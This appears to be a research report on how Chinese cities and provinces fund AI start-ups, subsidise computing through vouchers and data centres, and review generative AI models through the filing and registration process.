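| Zhipu | March 2024, about five years after it started | More than a fifth of money raised before listing | Worth $95 billion in June 2026 |
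| Baichuan | July 2024, in its second year | Not published | Left the frontier in 2025 |
| StepFun | December 2024, in its second year | Not published | Reportedly raised $717 million in January 2026 |
| Moonshot | May 2026, about three years after it started | Not published | Worth $30 billion in June 2026 |
| MiniMax | No major stake known | Not published, probably small | Worth $17.7 billion in June 2026 |
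| DeepSeek | No local fund identified | 19% of money raised in 2026, nearly all from national investors | Worth $91.7 billion in November 2026 |
| 01.AI | None known | Not published | Left the frontier in 2025 |

If cities are good at picking successful companies, they should have invested before success was obvious, and the companies they chose should have done better than others. iFlytek and StepFun meet the first condition, and Zhipu partly meets it. Beijing's fund invested five years after Zhipu was founded, but before most of the rise in its value. A stake bought at a valuation of 20 billion yuan was worth about 30 times as much by June 2026, before allowing for new shares issued in the meantime.

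The Beijing AI fund's investment in Baichuan makes it hard to credit this gain to good judgement. The fund bought into both Baichuan and Zhipu in 2024, when they had the same valuation, and later into Moonshot. Shanghai state investors took stakes in all three and in StepFun. A fund that buys shares in most of the serious candidates will own a winner without having to predict which one it will be. This can still be a sensible way to invest. A fund that had put equal amounts into Zhipu and Baichuan in mid-2024 and lost everything on Baichuan would still have had about 15 times its total investment on paper two years later.

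Testing the second condition requires a list of companies drawn up before anyone knew the results. In 2024, Chinese media began calling six start-ups the "AI tigers": Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. By the end of that year, local government funds had publicly invested in Zhipu, StepFun and Baichuan. Two of those three are still frontier developers, as are two of the three without known local government investment, Moonshot and MiniMax.

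Six companies are far too few to prove that local money made no difference, and some early state stakes may never have become public. But nothing in the comparison suggests that cities chose better than private investors. The list also leaves out DeepSeek, which hardly anyone counted as a tiger in early 2024 but which later overtook nearly all of the six.

The timing of cities' investments mostly fits the view that they back companies already doing well. Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought into Zhipu within weeks of R1's success, and Beijing and Shanghai invested in Moonshot after its valuation passed $10 billion. Government-linked investors also became more active across the industry, taking part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to figures from the US data company PitchBook reported by Lazarus. Officials' fear of visible losses may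 explain the wait.

Even a late investor can matter if a company is running out of money. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent an average of 327 million yuan a month more than it earned. The funding rounds announced that March, worth about 1.8 billion yuan, would have covered that shortfall for five and a half months. Zhipu ended June with 2.55 billion yuan in cash. Without the March money, it would have had about 750 million, enough for little more than two months.

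Zhipu might have filled the gap by borrowing, selling other investments or finding private buyers for its shares. It might also have cut its research, as Baichuan and 01.AI did. Most of its 2026 revenue came from models that grew out of research it funded in 2025, so the cities that joined late may have helped a fourth strong start-up keep competing with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

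## How much computing do local governments pay for?

A Chinese city may pay half or more of a small AI company's computing bill, but it pays very little of a frontier developer's. Compute vouchers, which subsidise rented computing power, are usually capped at 20 million yuan or less per company per year. Local governments also help build data centres through grants, cheap loans and cheap electricity. The building boom added a lot of capacity, but some of it is idle because it is poorly suited to training large models.

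### How a company claims a voucher

Chengdu, in western China, started its computing voucher programme in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. After a meeting in December 2023, the NDRC included vouchers in its guidance for a national data-centre plan, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. At least 17 city governments later promised them. The vouchers were typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 (about 1 to 2 million yuan), according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by OODA Loop.

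Shenzhen's version is a "training voucher". Under the city's 2025 application guide, a company first signs a contract with a computing provider on the city's approved list. It then applies online to the science and technology bureau, attaching the contract, audited accounts, a tax certificate and proof that the project's main staff work full-time in Shenzhen. The bureau checks the application, publishes its proposed decision for comment and issues the voucher within 60 working days. The company gives the voucher to the provider as part payment. Under the city's 2026 redemption guide, the provider gets the money only after it has done the work, and it can't have ownership ties to the customer. These rules make it hard for a company to turn a voucher into cash.

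The voucher pays for training and for testing partly trained models, but not for the computing a company needs to serve its customers. It covers at most 50% of a contract, or 60% if the company is less than a year old. A company must spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on computing to qualify, and it can claim no more than 10 million yuan a year. An established company would therefore get the following:

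| Annual computing bill (yuan) | Largest possible voucher (yuan) | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | None | 0% |
| 4 million | 2 million | 50% |
| 20 million | 10 million | 50% |
| 200 million | 10 million | 5% |
| 2.2 billion | 10 million | 0.5% |

Shenzhen has raised the limit on its computing subsidies, especially for larger companies. In the 2024 guide, the limit was 3 million yuan for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million for larger ones. A year later the city raised it to 10 million for all companies. Longgang, one of Shenzhen's districts, has its own subsidy, which covers up to 30% of a company's computing bill, to a maximum of 6 million yuan.

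Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models, for two years from December 2024, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). If all of that went on vouchers, 50 companies claiming the maximum would use up a year's money. The 500 million yuan is a small part of what Shenzhen spends on AI. The head of the city's AI industry office said the city and its districts would raise 4.5 billion yuan to fund AI policies in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *Shenzhen to Release a Policy on Humanoid Robots* (2025).

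### Does Shanghai pay 30% or 80% of the rent?

In July 2025, Shanghai's industry department issued measures that provide 600 million yuan of compute vouchers. Under the measures, the city pays up to 30% of the fees for renting computing power. For young, small companies, the city and the district together may pay up to 100%, for one year at most. Tom's Hardware put the subsidy at up to 80% of rental fees, but that figure doesn't appear in the measures.

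Two other accounts are consistent with the original text. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), an official English summary, gives the 30% rate but omits the special rate. Jiemian's *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* gives a range of 30% to 100% for all of the city's AI vouchers, which also cover data purchases and access to models. The correct rate for an established company is 30%.

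Some places set a low cap on how much a company can receive at the most generous rate. Start-ups in Shanghai's Pudong and Xuhui districts can get up to 1 million yuan of each kind of voucher, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). The July 2025 measures do not cap the ordinary 30% subsidy per company, so a large developer could in principle claim a large sum.

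The amount of computing the 600 million yuan supports depends on who gets it. The vouchers help pay for 2 billion yuan of computing if they cover 30% of every recipient's costs, but only 600 million yuan if they cover the full cost.

Shanghai has since added subsidies for particular industries. It encouraged districts to give advertising companies up to 20 million yuan each a year, then in July 2026 offered up to 40 million yuan towards rented computing for industrial models and AI agents. An AI company that serves factories or advertisers can now get far more than the typical voucher.

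### Beijing's large customers and Hangzhou's flexible cap

Beijing's 2025 city voucher programme was aimed at large users of computing. A company that trained models had to have a project with at least 80 million yuan of computing to qualify. Companies that ran platforms for other firms' models faced the same minimum, and their platforms had to process at least a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. The minimum for developers of general-purpose AI agents was 20 million yuan. Few start-ups could meet these conditions, but Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance were obvious candidates.

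In 2026 the city opened the programme to research institutes, open-source projects and models that complete filing or registration after 1 January 2026. It also dropped the 80 million yuan minimum, so a smaller developer can now qualify by filing or registering a model with the regulator.

E-Town, a development zone in Beijing, has a separate scheme for companies that operate there. It issues 100 million yuan of vouchers a year, which cover up to 30% of a company's computing bill.

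Hangzhou raised its voucher budget to 250 million yuan a year in July 2024. The city pays up to 30% of the bill for computing on Chinese chips and 20% for computing on other chips. The ceiling is normally 8 million yuan, but the city may relax it for companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on.

| Place | Money announced (yuan) | Share of bill | Ceiling per company (yuan) |
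|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 million | 30%; up to 100% for young, small companies | None in the general measures |
| Shenzhen | Up to 500 million a year for model development and training | 50%; 60% in a company's first year | 10 million a year |
| Hangzhou | 250 million a year | 30% on Chinese chips; 20% on others | 8 million, with exceptions |
| Beijing E-Town | 100 million a year | 30% | 20 million a year |

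These four programmes total 1.45 billion yuan a year if Shanghai spends its whole budget within 12 months and all of Shenzhen's money goes to vouchers. Beijing's city programme would add to this, but some of the money may go unspent if too few companies qualify.

### One developer's bill

Zhipu spent about 1.1 billion yuan on computing in the first half of 2025. That was roughly 70% of its research spending and nearly six times its revenue.

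At that rate, a typical voucher of 1 to 2 million yuan would have covered four to eight hours of Zhipu's spending. Shanghai's whole programme would have covered a little over three months, and all four programmes in the table together about eight months. Zhipu is one of seven frontier developers and is far from the richest.

A company with Zhipu's bill could not have relied on Shanghai's uncapped 30% subsidy either. Its computing would have cost 2.2 billion yuan over a full year, and 30% of that is 660 million yuan, more than the city had for all applicants. Shanghai would have had to give the company a lower rate or turn other applicants away.

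Zhipu spent far more on computing than the 80 million yuan minimum for Beijing's 2025 voucher, but there is no sign in its accounts that the city paid a significant part of the cost. Its "other income", which should include any grants, was 4.6 million yuan in the first half of 2025, less than half a percent of its computing cost. That figure could exclude vouchers if providers deducted them before billing Zhipu. But even a subsidy of 20 million yuan, E-Town's annual ceiling, would have covered less than 2% of six months' computing.

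### Who gains from a voucher

The companies that gain most from subsidies spend between a few hundred thousand and perhaps 20 million yuan a year on computing. A start-up that adapts an existing model for hospitals might spend 4 million. If Shenzhen pays half, the start-up can rent twice as much computing for the same money, or hire several more engineers.

A voucher also makes each extra hour of computing cheaper until the company reaches the ceiling. After that, the subsidy is a fixed sum and the company pays full price for any further hours. A frontier developer would therefore accept the money but has little reason to rent more computing because of it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute similarly concludes that vouchers can support smaller, specialised models and start-ups' running costs, but not the training of large general-purpose models.

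Data-centre owners benefit too. Shenzhen's vouchers are valid only with approved providers, which must have a registered company or branch in the city and offer at least 300 PFLOPS of AI computing. (A PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS, or a million billion calculations a second.) Suppose an approved provider charges 10 million yuan for a job that an unapproved one in another province would do for 6 million. With a 50% voucher, the developer pays only 5 million, so it chooses the approved provider. Of the 5 million yuan the city spends, 1 million is a saving for the developer and 4 million covers the higher price of local computing.

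Some local governments openly use subsidies to fill their data centres. In 2025 Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, created what it calls a mechanism to "absorb" computing resources. Companies, universities and research institutes can get up to 1 million yuan to use public computing platforms that the district has approved. The amount depends partly on the user's revenue, investment and contribution to employment, measures that superiors also use to judge local leaders.

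Vouchers can do little about a shortage of advanced chips. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, said that a voucher helps with cost but "won't help with the scarcity of the resources", as quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*. Vouchers can increase the amount of computing that companies use if a cluster is half empty, but if 20 companies want a cluster that can serve only ten, giving all of them vouchers may just push up the rent. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger in practice.

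### Why so many places built data centres

Local leaders had reason to want data centres. Construction raises local investment and GDP within a leader's short posting, and unlike a research team, a data centre can't move to Beijing. The central government also encouraged building "moderately ahead" of demand (Tao 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). More than 30 cities were developing AI computing centres by late 2025.

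Cities offered builders of computing centres several kinds of help. In 2023 Xiamen, a port in Fujian province, promised grants for new AI computing centres of at least 100 PFLOPS and said it would ask the province for cheaper electricity. Hangzhou's 2024 measures subsidise the interest on loans for approved projects worth at least 50 million yuan. The city pays up to 1.5 percentage points of the interest rate, with a limit of 10 million yuan a year per company.

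Poorer western provinces had the most to gain from a national plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Western China has plenty of wind and solar power, and its cool weather lowers cooling costs. Solar electricity there could cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an analysis in The Strategist, an Australian think tank's commentary site. Under the plan, western centres would handle energy-intensive work that could wait, and eastern centres would handle work that needed an immediate response.

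The plan succeeded in getting data centres built. By 2024 it had 633 large data centres in operation, and China's total computing power had reached 268 EFLOPS, above the target of 200. Provinces outside the plan also built data centres. Shaanxi, for example, built 22 large ones and three industrial parks for data companies in the hope of being added to the plan.

The plan did much less to move work from east to west. The Strategist found that eastern data still mostly goes to eastern centres. Remote areas lacked the fibre-optic cables to carry huge volumes of data, and operators struggled to find skilled staff and local customers. Guizhou, the province most closely associated with the plan, has not made a profit on its data centres despite heavy subsidies.

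The analysis also cites delays in sending data over long distances as a cause. That explanation is convincing for financial trading or the control of machines, but less so for chatbots. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through a fibre-optic cable, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer. For most language models, the cost and capacity of the network probably matter more than the distance itself.

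### What "20 to 30% use" means

The Strategist reports that some data centres in western China run at only 20 to 30% of capacity, against a national goal of more than 60%. Tom's Hardware gives the same range, also for "some" centres. Neither gives an average or explains how use was measured. The range is best read as describing the worst cases, and it does not show that 70 to 80% of China's AI computing is idle.

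"Use" can also mean different things. Suppose a centre has space for 10,000 chips and has installed 8,000. Customers have rented 4,000 of those, and the rented chips are busy half the time. The centre is 80% full, 50% of its installed chips are rented, and an average of 25% are busy at any moment. Any of these figures could be reported as the centre's use, so an official who wants to show success can choose 80% and a critic can choose 25%.

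Another widely quoted figure, more than 500 new data-centre projects in China, counts projects announced in 2023 and 2024, many of which were unfinished at the end of 2024. It also gives a small municipal centre the same weight as a huge one, so it is a better measure of how many places joined the boom than of how much capacity they added.

Estimates of total capacity are hard to compare. Tao gives a national figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, nearly three times the 268 EFLOPS reported for 2024. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tao's figure measures calculations in FP16, a low-precision format that AI chips handle especially fast, and the earlier figure probably uses another measure. Neither total shows how many of the chips could work together on a large model.

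### Idle centres and a shortage of training chips

China can have empty data centres and too few training chips at the same time because computing power is not interchangeable. Tao notes that many western sites still concentrate on storage and general-purpose computing. Their servers can host websites or government records but are of little use for training a language model.

Many of the centres that do have AI chips are small. Hangzhou's Binjiang district planned to expand its AI computing centre to at least 500 PFLOPS by 2025, and to 1,000 if possible. An Nvidia H100, an American AI chip released in 2022, performs about 1 PFLOPS in FP16, so Binjiang's target was equivalent to about 500 to 1,000 of them. Xiamen's minimum of 100 PFLOPS for a grant is equivalent to about 100. By comparison, DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia chips of similar speed to train its V3 model in 2024, and V3 was famous for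 needing unusually little computing.

Ten centres with 1,000 chips each can serve ten small customers well, but even when joined together they can't easily replace a single cluster of 10,000 chips. To train a large model, developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which exchange results after every step, and connections between cities are far slower than those inside one building.

Mixing different kinds of chips causes a similar loss. Suppose a centre has 1,000 fast chips and adds 1,000 that are half as fast. If the developer divides the work equally, the fast chips finish each step early and sit idle until the slow ones finish. The cluster then does no more work than the original 1,000 chips did alone. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but they have to adapt the software to do so, and chips from different makers often need different software anyway. The Strategist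 lists incompatible chip systems and a shortage of reliable operators among the reasons the centres never became one national network.

A local government can meet its computing target without helping developers. Chongqing's plan counts 30,000 PFLOPS of available AI computing in 2025, which on paper is about 15 times the capacity of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. But if that capacity is split among many small clusters with different chips, it may not be able to train one such model efficiently. An official still gets credit for the full 30,000 PFLOPS, because the indicator measures capacity and not how developers use it.

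### Cheap power and Chinese chips

US export controls limit China's access to the best foreign chips, and the central government wants data centres to buy Chinese ones. Local subsidies increasingly depend on whether data centres use Chinese chips. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity bills by up to 50% for large data centres that do, according to Tao.

The discount partly makes up for the chips' lower efficiency. If a Chinese chip needs twice as much electricity as a foreign one for the same job, a 50% discount makes their electricity costs equal. But electricity is only part of the price of computing. If it accounts for 15% of a data centre's costs, halving the electricity bill reduces total costs by 7.5%, and the developer saves that much only if the data centre passes on the whole discount.

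Compensation for using less efficient chips explains these discounts at least as well as weak demand for the new centres does. The Strategist treats the discounts as further evidence of weak demand, but a province that only wanted to fill empty buildings would have offered them for foreign chips as well.

Other local governments subsidise the purchase of Chinese hardware. Shanghai pays up to 10% of the cost of setting up computing facilities based on Chinese technology. It aims to have 200 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2027, more than 70% of it from Chinese technology. Beijing's E-Town gives cloud companies up to 10% of the price of servers with Chinese AI chips, capped at 10 million yuan.

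Vouchers can also steer developers toward Chinese chips. In Hangzhou, a developer pays 70% of the bill on Chinese chips and 80% on foreign ones. A job therefore costs the developer less on Chinese chips as long as its full price is less than 1.14 times (80 ÷ 70) the price on foreign chips. Wenzhou, another city in Zhejiang, recommends subsidies of 30% for computing on Chinese chips and 10% for other computing, which would raise the limit to 1.29 times (90 ÷ 70).

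This incentive disappears for large customers. Once a job costs 40 million yuan, the developer reaches Hangzhou's normal ceiling of 8 million yuan whichever chips it chooses. Wenzhou's ceiling is 500,000 yuan a year, so the incentive there disappears once the bill reaches 5 million yuan. Frontier developers, whose choice of chips matters most for China's technological independence, are the least affected by the difference in rates.

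Direct orders have more effect. Tao reports that by November 2025, new guidelines required every data centre with government support to use only Chinese chips, and that some unfinished projects had to replace foreign chips they had already installed. A developer that rents from such a centre must therefore adapt its models to Chinese hardware.

Engineers have to rewrite and tune software built for Nvidia chips, then work out why training runs fail or slow down, which takes time as well as money. Developers told Alvin Wang Graylin in 2026 that this work adds to the burden of having fewer chips (Graylin and colleagues). The burden is heaviest for developers with few engineers, while a company such as Alibaba can spread the cost over many models. A start-up that uses a subsidised cluster could easily lose part of the subsidy to extra salaries.

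### The shortage in 2026

By mid-2026, developers were still short of advanced chips but had learned to work around the shortage, which Graylin calls "a managed condition rather than a crisis". People he met at the Shanghai conference put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, and it showed a system that links as many as 8,192. This can speed up training but does less to reduce the cost of answering users.

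Graylin found that developers still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners outside China. This limits how much a city can contribute, even though it may have thousands of idle chips, because the computing its best developer wants is in another country. Shanghai has tried to adapt with a 2025 plan for AI cloud services that encourages companies to build computing facilities overseas and connect them with those in China.

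Local governments still offer developers "limited compute", in Graylin's words, along with offices and access to city and provincial leaders. The people he spoke to often considered access to leaders the most valuable. This is consistent with the size of the vouchers, since a mayor who can speed up a power connection or introduce a large state-owned customer may help a frontier developer more than a 10-million-yuan subsidy.

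Several developers told Graylin that the shortage also affects safety, because a laboratory with too little computing is likely to test its models less thoroughly. They have an interest in saying so, because they want the United States to relax its export controls. Still, a developer with a fixed number of chips would plausibly rather use them to improve or sell a model than to test it for dangers. The vouchers described above do little to change this, because developers do not have to use any of the subsidised computing for safety tests.

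### Local money beside the technology companies

In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of about 127 billion a year. The four voucher programmes in the table above add up to about 1% of that yearly average. Including ByteDance, Tencent and the state telecommunications companies would make the local share smaller. Including vouchers from other places would raise it, but the amounts Tom's Hardware reports for Chengdu (100 million yuan) and Shandong (30 million) would raise it only slightly.

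The local share of spending on data centres is much harder to estimate. A city-owned company may own the building, a state bank may lend the money, and a technology company may supply and run the servers. The province may sell the centre cheap electricity, a discount that does not appear in any budget for AI. Tao names large technology companies and state-owned enterprises as the leading builders, but some of those enterprises belong to local governments.

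The published subsidies are small compared with the cost of construction. Shanghai and E-Town pay at most a tenth of eligible costs. Hangzhou's maximum interest subsidy of 10 million yuan would take 1.5 percentage points off the interest rate on a loan of about 670 million yuan. A city can therefore help start a project many times larger than its own contribution, and the owner and the bank bear most of the loss if the project doesn't attract customers. When the owner is a city-owned company, its loss falls on the city, often after the mayor who approved the project has left the post.

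## Who tests a generative AI model before release, and how much does the province decide?

A city pays very little of a frontier developer's computing bill, but the provincial cyberspace office can delay the developer's first public release. A company must file its own generative AI model before offering it to the public in mainland China. The provincial office reviews the model, and in at least some provinces tests it, before sending the case to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which makes the final decision. If a company only builds an application on a model that someone else has filed, the provincial office decides alone.

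### From self-assessment to filing number

The Interim Measures give little detail on how filing works. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under a procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Under that procedure, a company reported its algorithm online within ten working days of launching the service. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, published under the pseudonym Bit Wise, cites lawyers who said regulators had since built a second, much harder procedure for generative AI alongside it. One lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

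Guangzhou's guide to model filing describes the harder procedure step by step. The company gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office, assesses its own model and assembles the documents, which include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also gives the office two kinds of test account, one with its extra filters on and one with them off, so officials can see how much of the model's good behaviour comes from the model itself and how much from the filters that block bad answers.

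The provincial office checks the documents and runs security tests. If it is not satisfied, it tells the company what to change, and the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. The office then sends the case to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A model that passes receives a filing number and a place on a public list. A model that fails the CAC's review has to go through filing again, so both the company and the province have good reason to fix problems early.

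Mercedes-Benz took its in-car assistant through both stages in 2025. Beijing first "recommended" the model for filing, and several national authorities, including the CAC, then reviewed it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The whole review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, which analysed more than 6,000 registry records.

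### The lighter route for applications

Registration is for applications that call a filed model directly, such as a travel app that sends its customers' questions to Qwen. The company does not have to submit a security assessment report, and the CAC does not review the application. The company receives a "launch number" instead of a filing number and must display it to users.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, makes the boundary between the two routes unclear. Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi, lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, write that a company can normally write prompts for a filed model or connect it to the company's own documents without a new filing. Substantial retraining can turn the filed model into a separate model that needs its own filing. No public rule specifies how much retraining that takes. Companies bring both kinds of application to their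 local office first, so the office probably has considerable influence over which route they follow.

Of the 201 models that Beijing had filed by early January 2026, 109 were fine-tuned versions of models already on the list, and companies had developed the other 92 independently, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

### What the tests measure

A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets the pass marks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Compliance is officially voluntary, but the standard's introduction lists filing, registration and testing among its uses. The 41 organisations listed as drafters include no provincial cyberspace office, but they do include DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and MiniMax, developers whose own models are tested against the standard.

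| What testers check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| The model's answers | At least 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused |

The two refusal rates come from *TC260 National AI Standards*, a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. A company keeps one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and testers sample 300. Because the model may refuse only a limited share of ordinary questions, a developer cannot pass by training it to avoid every political subject.

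The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first four groups contain 29 risks and cover content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. The fifth contains the other two risks, which concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any filter removes bad answers, so the unfiltered test account is important.

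Chongqing's plan has two binding AI indicators, one on training data and one on model output. Both use the same thresholds that companies already have to show they meet when they file, so the plan adds little. It is therefore weaker evidence of local concern for safety than the word "binding" suggests.

None of the 31 risks covers a model's dangerous capabilities. The standard sets no pass mark for how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, how much it could help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Developers must look for security holes in their code and for hidden backdoors (triggers that make a model misbehave), but those checks mainly protect the model from attackers.

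The pass mark is also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. If testers sample 1,000 answers, a model can pass with 100 that contain forbidden content. Filters may catch most of those. A regulator can tolerate an occasional offensive answer, but a single complete answer on making a biological weapon could be disastrous. Some questions about weapons may be in the set that a model has to refuse, but a model passes even if it answers one in 20 of the questions in that set.

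### A registration or a licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy describe the pre-release procedure in nearly opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote that many companies do not need a licence and are "merely required to register their security assessment filings" with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise quoted both statements and interviewed several lawyers between April and June 2024 to find out which was right.

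Those interviews support Sheehan's account of filing. The lawyers, who had guided companies through the process, described several rounds of testing and adjustment before launch. A company cannot offer its model to the public unless the model satisfies the CAC, so the CAC has the main power of a licensing authority.

According to the lawyers, there are no known refusals because a company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again, so it never formally fails, although it may be stuck in this cycle for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed filing. That is not a pass rate, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have applied.

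Zhang's description fits registration better, since registration is local and involves less paperwork. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues more broadly that the Chinese government lacks a strong commitment to regulating AI companies strictly, because it invests in them, buys from them and supplies them with data. This could be true even if filing is a licence in practice, because a regulator can have the power to block a model and seldom use it. Zhang calls the security assessment a "licensing requirement" in the same paper, so her disagreement with Sheehan is partly about how strictly regulators use their power.

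### Does the province test the model or forward the papers?

Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only forward documents to the CAC. Some also said that the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations, which they did not name. Bit Wise suggests that practice may differ between provinces. The lawyers agreed that the procedures kept changing.

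Guangzhou's guide requires Guangdong's provincial office to test a model before sending it on, though practice may differ. Beijing's "recommendation" of the Mercedes-Benz model could have followed either a full test or a check of the documents.

A province that only forwards papers can speed up or delay a filing but has little influence over the result. A province that tests the model has more influence, because whether an answer is acceptable is often a matter of judgement. Suppose testers read 1,000 answers and find 870 acceptable, 70 clearly forbidden and 60 debatable. A strict office that counts the debatable answers as failures gives the model 87% and sends it back, while a lenient office that accepts them gives it 93% and passes it to the CAC. The lenient score will matter little if the CAC then tests the model thoroughly, but if the CAC mostly checks the province's report, the province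 has in effect made the decision.

The CAC may be too busy to test models thoroughly. One lawyer said in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up with the number of filings and was considering full reviews only for high-risk models. Its workload has grown considerably since then.

Some provincial offices also review models built by other parts of their own government. An information centre under the government of Guangxi, in southern China, developed a legal model for the country's dealings with South-East Asia, according to Qian. The centre and the region's cyberspace office answer to the same leadership, so the office would be obstructing its superiors' project if it rejected the model.

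### Filings by province

By the end of October 2026, companies and other organisations had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications across China, according to the CAC's announcement of filings for September and October (2026). The earlier totals in the table come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and a July 2026 report by the business news outlet Yicai.

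| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings averaged 37 a month in 2025 and 64 a month from July to October 2026. Registrations grew faster, from about 28 a month to 89. A national campaign against unfiled and unregistered services began in April 2026 and probably explains part of the increase.

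Five provincial-level governments handle most of this work. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80% of the models and applications in Qian's data, and the top three account for more than 60%. In April 2025, Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found that the same five accounted for nearly 80% of 3,739 generative AI tools, a total that includes entries from the older algorithm procedure.

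Beijing had filed 325 models by 28 October 2026, according to a notice on the city news site Qianlong, or 26% of the national total. In January the city claimed a 30% share, but its 201 models were 27% of the 748 filed nationally by the end of 2025, so it may have used an older national total.

The number of filings is a poor guide to a company's strength. Trivium found 66 entries for Alibaba and its affiliates but three for DeepSeek, because a large group files separately for its apps and subsidiaries. Some groups also deal with more than one province. In the older procedure, the filing number for Alibaba's shopping site Tmall begins with Hangzhou's area code, while the number for its food-delivery service Ele.me begins with Shanghai's. A company with offices in several places could in theory choose the most lenient regulator, but there is no evidence that any has done so.

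### Filing as an economic achievement

Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, told the city's legislature in January 2026 that Beijing had consistently ranked first in the country for filed models, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). The count appeared again in October at a press conference on the city's economy. Sun and Zhang (2026), reporters for Science and Technology Daily, listed the 319 models filed by then alongside figures for growth and investment.

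The city of Beijing also helps companies complete the review. It said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two and helped 54 models get through the process, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The city's cyberspace office has confirmed the general claim but not the exact numbers. In an official briefing in July, republished by Qianlong, its deputy director, Li Degang, said four "large model ecosystem service stations" had greatly shortened the process and reduced its cost, but he gave no figure in months. The stations explain the rules, guide companies through filing and do a first check of their documents, free of charge.

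Li also announced a plan to let the stations handle registrations. The cyberspace office would spot-check applications that the stations had approved and assess each station every year on the number of registrations and the quality of the products. The spot checks and the assessment of quality would give the stations a reason to be careful. But problems in approved applications may go undetected, so Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that the stations would put too much effort into approvals.

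Qian reports that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces pay companies a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each model filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Beijing now offers an indirect reward by opening its compute vouchers to newly filed or registered models.

These rewards could make it worthwhile to file a model that few people want. A company that spent 400,000 yuan fine-tuning an existing model and 300,000 getting it through filing would make 300,000 from a 1 million yuan reward before it had any customers. Qian warns that some companies may be filing for this reason, so the totals partly reflect how generous local governments are. The rewards matter much less to a frontier developer. Xuhui's maximum reward would have paid for about 20 hours of Zhipu's computing in the first half of 2025.

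The city's cyberspace office and the CAC decide whether a model passes, so a district that pays for filings does not control the tests. The conflict of interest is greater at the city level in Beijing, where the leaders who boast about the number of filings also oversee the office that reviews the models.

### Does a faster filing mean an easier test?

Beijing could have halved its filing time without making the tests easier. Suppose a company needs six weeks to prepare its documents, the city needs three weeks to review them, two rounds of correction take another six weeks and the CAC takes two. The total is 17 weeks, or about four months. An experienced adviser might cut that to eight weeks by halving the preparation time and making the corrections unnecessary.

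The average time would also fall if the city stopped sending weak models back, so a lower average alone doesn't show whether the city is helping companies or being more lenient. Better evidence would be how often the CAC rejects models from each province, or how models filed before and after the change behave in public use, but nobody has published either.

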